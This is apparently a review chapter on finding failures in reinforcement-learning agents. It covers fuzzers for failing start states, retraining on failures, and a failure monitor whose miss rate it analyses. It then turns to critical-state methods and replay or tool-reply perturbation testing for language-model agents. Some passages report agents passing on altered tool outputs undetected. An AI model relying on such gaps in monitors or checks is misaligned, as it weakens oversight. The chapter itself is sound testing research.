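In all four tasks, PRT needed less than half as many tests as random testing to find the first failure. In Humanoid, though, random testing seems to have taken longer than usual by chance. The agent failed in 112 of 100,000 random tests, so the first failure should take about 893 tests on average. PRT needed 41 per cent fewer tests than that average, compared with 58 per cent fewer than random testing actually took. PRT's advantage over CureFuzz and QDFuzz in Humanoid was not statistically significant.

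MDPFuzz did best in MountainCar, where starts with low returns form a ring around the failing ones and lead the search to them. Its 96 tests do not include the 2,000 successful runs it needed beforehand. PRT did worse there because the researchers had expected the failures to lie in the exact middle of the range, but the failures were slightly to one side.

MDPFuzz ranked first in Kang and colleagues' comparison but did worse than random testing in three of these four tasks. One reason is that Kang and colleagues counted every failure found in 12 hours, which favours a method that can turn one failure into many variants. Lin, Meng and Zheng instead stopped at the first failure. Their agents also failed much less often, so the fuzzers had less to guide them.

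To see where failures occur, Lin, Meng and Zheng ran up to 100,000 tests on agents trained with three algorithms in each of CartPole, LunarLander and MountainCar. Many failures formed solid blocks within the range of starting conditions. In each task, these blocks lay in the region expected to be hard, whichever algorithm had trained the agent. Other failures were isolated points elsewhere. PRT finds the blocks quickly because it tests hard starts first, but it can find the isolated points only by testing the whole range evenly, which is slow. In a task like Humanoid, where the start consists of 47 numbers, even coverage is impossible, because testing every combination of just two values per number would take about 140 trillion tests.

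### Retraining on failures

Pang and colleagues labelled the aircraft system's failures with the correct actions and trained the system on them. MDPFuzz then found 29 failures in 12 hours, down from 139, and the average reward from 3,000 ordinary starts stayed the same. But they searched for remaining failures only with MDPFuzz, which had also found the failures used for training.

Kang and colleagues also tested retrained agents with other fuzzers. They retrained the BipedalWalker agent on failures found by one method at a time, mixed with ordinary experience, so that slightly more than half of the training examples came from failed runs. The table shows the percentage change in the number of failures found after retraining.

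| Source of the failures | Found by the same method | Found by random testing | Found by MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8 | −8 | −24 |
| MDPFuzz | −20 | −11 | −20 |
| QDFuzz | −42 | +15 | +31 |
| G-Model | −14 | +28 | +15 |
| CureFuzz | 0 | +48 | +26 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12 | −18 | −7 |

Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's failures made the agent more robust against all six testing methods, reducing the number of failures each found by 2 to 80 per cent. Retraining on QDFuzz's failures appeared best when QDFuzz also tested the retrained agent, but random testing and MDPFuzz both found more failures than before retraining.

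Retraining also created new faults. The original agent failed from 16 of 1,000 fixed random starts. After retraining on the failures MDPFuzz found, it failed from 13, but it had previously handled 9 of those. After retraining on the failures QDFuzz found, it failed from 19, including 15 it had previously handled. A tester who repairs an agent this way therefore has to repeat the earlier tests, including those the agent passed.

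Eniser and colleagues looked for bug states during training and used them as extra starting points. This clearly reduced the number of bug states in two of six tasks, LunarLander and motorway driving. It helped slightly in two others and had mixed results in the last two. Policies with high returns became slightly less common, perhaps because training from bug states left less time for training from ordinary starting points.

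### Failure monitors

Researchers can also use failures to train a monitor, a separate network that watches the agent and predicts whether the run will end badly. Kang and colleagues trained monitors on 25-step extracts from BipedalWalker runs, 30 per cent of which ended in failure. The monitors correctly predicted 97 to 100 per cent of failures from the method that had supplied their training data, and 93 to 100 per cent of failures from other methods. False alarm rates were mostly below 1 per cent and never above 5.2 per cent.

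These results are less impressive than they look, partly because a monitor that always predicted success would be right 70 per cent of the time. The monitor trained on failures from random testing was right in 93.2 per cent of cases when tested on CureFuzz's failures, with a false-alarm rate of 0.24 per cent. If 30 per cent of those cases were failures, it missed about 22 per cent of the failures. The extracts from failed runs covered the last 25 steps before the fall, when the robot may already have been toppling, so the experiment doesn't show whether a monitor could warn early enough to help.

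### What no start reveals

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that changing only the starting state can miss faults. The bridge robot earns 10 points from every starting place, and no policy could do better, so there are no bug states to find and no differences in return to guide MDPFuzz. The search for boundary states can identify Bridge as dangerous, but a robot placed there chooses *keep* and passes the test, and it also passes at Junction. If the robot's sensors are accurate during testing, testing from every starting place would not reveal that a sensor error of just over 0.2 at Junction would make the robot lose 10 points.

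A tester could expose this weakness by including a constant sensor error among the starting conditions. The return is 10 for errors below 0.1, 9 for errors between 0.1 and 0.2, and −1 for errors above 0.2. A fuzzer that tried an error of 0.15 would keep it because it lowers the return, and a small further change could then reveal the large loss. The tester still could not tell from the return of −1 that most of the loss came from Junction, and would next have to perturb the observation in one state at a time.

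## Critical decisions in language-model agents

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that search the web, edit code or manage databases. Such an agent works in turns. At each turn, the model writes a message, which can call a tool such as a search engine, and the tool's output appears in the model's prompt at the next turn.

Researchers usually treat the whole prompt as the state, including the task, the agent's earlier messages and the tools' replies, and the agent's entire next message as the action. *CARL*, first released in December 2025, gives the example of an agent asked where Ruth Scurr's husband graduated. The agent searches for her husband, reads that he is the political theorist John Dunn, searches for Dunn's education, opens his Wikipedia page and answers King's College, Cambridge. This takes seven actions, including the steps in which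 the agent reads and summarises what it found.

Exact action values are unavailable for a language-model agent. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens, so a tester can't find the best, worst or average action by trying them all. Many of these agents also have no network that estimates values. Pernot and Retault (2026) point out in *Drowning in Routine* that such a network doubles the size of the model in training and is hard to train accurately.

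GRPO, a common training method, does without one. It runs the agent several times on the same task and gives every action in a run the same score:

score = (return of the run − average return of the group) / standard deviation of the group's returns

Even if only one action out of ten decided the result, all ten get the same credit or blame. Recent definitions of a critical state come mostly from attempts to fix this problem, so they pick out decisions worth training on, which may not be the ones most worth testing.

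### Routine states

Pernot and Retault call a state *s* routine if every action the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of returns:

P(R | s, a) = P(R | s, a′) for all a and a′ with π(a | s) > 0 and π(a′ | s) > 0

A state is critical unless the agent has about the same chance of success whichever action it takes. For example, a coding agent is in a critical state when it chooses which file to change. Once it has decided to look into the test failures, its next choice is not critical, because it is about as likely to fix the bug whether it reruns all the tests, reruns one or opens a saved log.

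By this definition, the bridge robot has no critical states. It always chooses keep, so it would never choose turn, even on Bridge. If it instead sampled its actions from its softmax probabilities, all three states would be critical, including Floor, where only one point is at stake.

The decision density ρ is the expected number of critical states in a run divided by the number of turns. Under GRPO, which scores whole runs, actions in routine states add noise to each training update but no useful signal. Scoring each action by its exact value avoids this. Pernot and Retault prove, under certain assumptions, that this method's signal-to-noise ratio exceeds that of whole-run scoring by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ, so cutting the density to a quarter doubles the advantage. Errors in estimated values also add noise. If they add σ² per turn, the factor becomes 1/√(ρ + σ²), which levels off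 once ρ is far below σ².

In Diluted Doors, a simulated task in which some choices of door matter and the rest lead to equivalent places, scoring each action gave a signal-to-noise ratio 2.3 times as high as whole-run scoring when every choice mattered, and 17.4 times as high when one in 51 did. The advantage grew by a factor of 7.6, close to the predicted √51, or 7.1. The effect on learning was smaller. Whole-run scoring took about as many training steps as per-action scoring when every choice mattered, and 2.1 times as many when one in 51 did. These counts leave out the extra rollouts that per-action scoring used to estimate values.

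The policy in these experiments was a small network, not a real language-model agent. Pernot and Retault say that nobody has measured the decision density of real agents, though it could be estimated with rollouts.

### Resampling one action

*CARL* measures criticality on a scale instead of dividing states into two kinds:

C(s) = standard deviation of R, with one action sampled from π(· | s) and the most likely tokens chosen from then on

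Because the later choices are fixed, the variation in reward comes from the resampled action. The researchers measured this variation in 294 states from 70 question-answering tasks. In more than half of the states, resampling the action had almost no effect on the reward. In about 10 per cent, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. If the reward is either 0 or 1, the resampled actions in those states succeed between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. States were more critical when the agent was about to search or open a page than when it was about to summarise or answer.

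Running the agent to the end many times from every state is too slow for training, so *CARL* uses entropy as a substitute. It samples several actions and averages −log π(a | s) divided by each action's length in tokens. The reported effect size means that, ignoring ties, a random high-criticality state had higher entropy than a random low-criticality one about 71 per cent of the time. One source of error is that different phrasings of the same search raise the entropy without changing the result.

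During training, *CARL* tries extra actions mainly in high-entropy states and updates the model only on states where it has tried more than one. When a 4-billion-parameter model could take up to 32 actions per task, another language model judged 61.9 per cent of its answers correct after training with *CARL*, compared with 59.7 per cent after GRPO. GRPO collected 115 actions per task and updated the model on all of them, while *CARL* collected 141 and updated the model on 32. With a limit of ten actions, choosing states at random instead of by entropy lowered *CARL*'s result from 60.5 to 58.1 per cent. Entropy is therefore useful for choosing states in this kind of training, even though it often ranks them wrongly.

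### Why high and low entropy can both be signs of criticality

Huang and colleagues treated low entropy as the sign of a critical state, which seems to contradict *CARL*. In the bridge example, the low-entropy rule identifies Bridge as critical, while the high-entropy rule identifies Floor and Junction.

With two actions, *CARL*'s measure has a simple form that explains the difference:

C(s) = difference in return between the actions × √(p(1 − p))

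Here p is the probability of one of the actions. The first factor is what is at stake, and the second is how undecided the policy is. Suppose the robot samples one action from its softmax probabilities and then always chooses keep:

| State | Difference in return | Probability of keep | Entropy in nats | C(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Bridge | 20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 4.3 |
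| Junction | 10 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 5.0 |

Entropy reflects only the second factor, how undecided the policy is. A rule that flags high-entropy states correctly flags Junction, where the robot is undecided and has 10 points to lose. It also raises a false alarm at Floor and misses Bridge, where the robot is nearly certain but has 20 points to lose.

Low entropy detects decisions that the policy has settled, which is a guide to the stakes only after maximum-entropy training like Huang and colleagues'.

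The two rules therefore suit different purposes. Someone training an agent wants states where the agent is undecided and a lot is at stake, since it has the most to learn there. Someone testing a finished agent also has to check the states where it is certain, because a fault or an attack can still cause a wrong action. If the robot became 99.99 per cent certain on Bridge, C(s) there would drop to 0.2, but the robot would still lose 20 points if it fell.

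A confident wrong action is unlikely to get much attention in *CARL*'s method, because its entropy is low. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), which studied single reasoning responses rather than tool use, found that the model tended to fail again when incorrect responses were restarted from a low-entropy passage. Restarting the same responses from a high-entropy passage led to more correct answers. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) examined more than 9,000 steps of agents doing household tasks in a text game and found that the entropy of even low-entropy steps changed substantially during training. This is consistent with the idea that confident steps can need correction, although a change in entropy doesn't prove that the original action was wrong.

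Resampling also gives no information about actions the agent never chooses. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) replayed coding agents four to six times from each of ten decision points, and at five of them the agent did the same thing every time. A tester has to force a different action at those points to see its effect, as in the measurement of loss under random actions.

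### Decisions that can be scored within a few turns

A final reward can vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the action under study. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, therefore look for decisions with a local score z, which becomes available within a few turns. With q(s, a) as the expected value of z after action a, a type of decision is critical if it meets three conditions in every state where it occurs:

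1. Once the state and z are known, the action gives no further information about the final return.
2. max q(s, a) − average q(s, a) ≥ Δ > 0, with the average taken over a reference policy's actions, so there is room for improvement.
3. The variance of q(s, a) over the policy's own actions is above zero, so some of its actions are better than others.

Without the limit on the number of turns, a researcher could set z to the final return itself and satisfy the first condition everywhere.

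The third condition separates the effect of the action from later luck:

variance of z = variance of q(s, a) over actions + average variance of z after a fixed action

In one early experiment, the agent correctly declined to act in every run of a group, yet the rewards ranged from 0 to 1 because of what happened afterwards. A filter that checked only whether rewards varied would have kept that group for training.

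To estimate the first term, Chen and colleagues sample n actions from the same state and continue m times after each:

estimate = variance of the n action averages − (average variance within an action) / m

The study used eight actions and four continuations per action. If success is a coin flip whatever the agent does, the variance within each action is 0.25, so the action averages still have a variance of 0.25/4 = 0.0625 through luck alone. The subtraction removes this variance on average.

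They tested the method on two kinds of task from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In missing-function tasks, the user requests something that needs a tool the agent doesn't have until the next turn. In missing-argument tasks, the agent has the tool but lacks a detail that the user supplies a turn later. The agent should wait in both cases and then act. The researchers trained a Gemma 4 model on either the waiting turn or the acting turn:

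| Task | Turn trained | Variance due to the action | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing function | Acting | 0.0267 | 14.0 | 28.3 |
| Missing function | Waiting | 0.0103 | 14.0 | 9.5 |
| Missing argument | Waiting | 0.0361 | 43.5 | 47.3 |
| Missing argument | Acting | 0.0000 | 43.5 | 44.5 |

In both tasks, training worked better on the turn with the higher variance. The evidence is strong for missing functions, where training on that turn gained an average of 14.3 points over four runs. For missing arguments, the results for the two turns differ by only about six of the 200 test tasks. The study also makes only two such comparisons, and random guessing would pick the better turn in both a quarter of the time.

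The critical turn can depend on the model. Chen and colleagues separately trained a Nemotron model on the waiting turn in missing-function tasks, and its score rose by 4.4 points, but they did not train it on the acting turn for comparison.

If the bridge robot is its own reference policy, no state meets the second condition, because the robot already takes the best action in every state. This is reasonable for training, but a tester who used the definition to choose states would have none to test.

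### Comparing a policy with an improved version

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), from February, finds critical states by asking where a better policy would act differently. A second language model reads what happened after each step and writes advice for that step. Adding the advice to the agent's prompt changes its action probabilities, and the method, RICL, combines these changes over several runs into an improved policy π′. The score of a state is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

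score(s) = Σ π′(a | s) ln[π′(a | s) / π(a | s)], summed over all actions a

The researchers tested this in a corridor with a key at one end and a locked door at the other, where they could calculate the correct scores. The two states that stood out were picking up the key and an earlier state on the way to it, where the agent's policy was flawed. RICL found both. When the researchers instead showed a language model 1,000 runs and asked it to name the critical state in each, it found only the key pickup. RICL needed about ten runs to estimate the advantage of each action as accurately as ordinary sampling did with about 1,000.

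This is good evidence for one very small task with four actions. The method has to list every action, which is impossible for free-form messages. The researchers suggest sampling actions instead. If the advice is wrong, the supposedly improved policy may be worse, and high scores will then mark the wrong states.

Suppose the bridge robot samples its actions, and the improved version adds a tenth of the difference in action value to each logit difference. The scores are then 0.001 at Floor, 0.03 on Bridge and 0.10 at Junction. Junction ranks first because the robot has the most to correct there.

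### Restarting agents to test them

These four papers use critical states mainly to direct training. Other studies show that a tester can restart a language-model agent partway through a task, or change one tool's reply, and measure what follows. There is much less evidence that choosing where to intervene by criticality finds more faults than choosing at random.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) came closest to measuring criticality directly. Zhang took 172 turns from an agent's runs in a household text game and replayed each with the original action and with four alternatives. Zhang defined a turn's effect as the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. Zhang ran 16 continuations for each of the five actions, then repeated the whole measurement with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

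The two sets of measurements agreed fairly well on the size of the effects (correlation 0.74) but poorly on the order of the turns (rank correlation 0.33). The order probably differed because many turns had so little effect that chance decided their rank. Only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero in the second set. A tester who wants a reliable ranking may therefore need more than 80 continuations per turn.

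Zhang also tried to rescue 30 failed runs by going back to the turn where the agent was least confident and switching to the most successful alternative action. This raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action. The gain was 3.3 points larger than when the turn was chosen at random, but the uncertainty range for that difference was −2.1 to 13.3, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing the least confident turn works better.

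In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) restarted two agents from every step but the last in each of 1,864 runs. They gave four kinds of help, such as advice from a critic or an action from a stronger model, and collected about 82,000 continuations. On tasks involving simulated phone apps, a combination of 14 uncertainty measures distinguished failed runs from successful ones up to 73 per cent of the time. But the measures were of little use for choosing where in a failed run to intervene. For one kind of help, the best measure had a typical rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of intervening at each step.

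Their results show where help works, which may not be where errors do harm. Help has no benefit at a dangerous step if the agent already makes the right choice. Help at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that drop could be due to chance, because a rerun of a perfect run can only do as well or worse. Zhang avoided this problem by also rerunning the original action.

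A tester can also change a tool's reply instead of the agent's actions, which corresponds to perturbing the observation. *When Tools Fail* (2026) replaces one tool's reply with an error message or a plausible but wrong result, and uses the same replacement for every model. The task's designers specify which tool fails, so the faults don't depend on how critical the step is for a particular agent. *AgentPerturb* (2026) alters four parts of the agents' input in three ways and finds that which part is altered matters more than how it is altered. The agents often pass on altered information without detecting a problem.

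The final result of such a test can be ambiguous. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later tool call may reveal the true information in one run but not in another. If both runs fail, only the agent in the first run had a chance to notice the fault, and a tester who records only the final result can't tell the two failures apart.

Restarting an agent properly requires restoring its prompt and everything else that affects the run, including files, databases and random number generators. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, had two language-model reviewers examine 41 papers on agent failures. One reviewer found only one paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three.

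Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested whether restored states behave like the original run, using a fixed policy instead of a language model. They saved 24 states in an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies of each state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states omitted the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final grade, so comparing only grades would not have revealed the problem.
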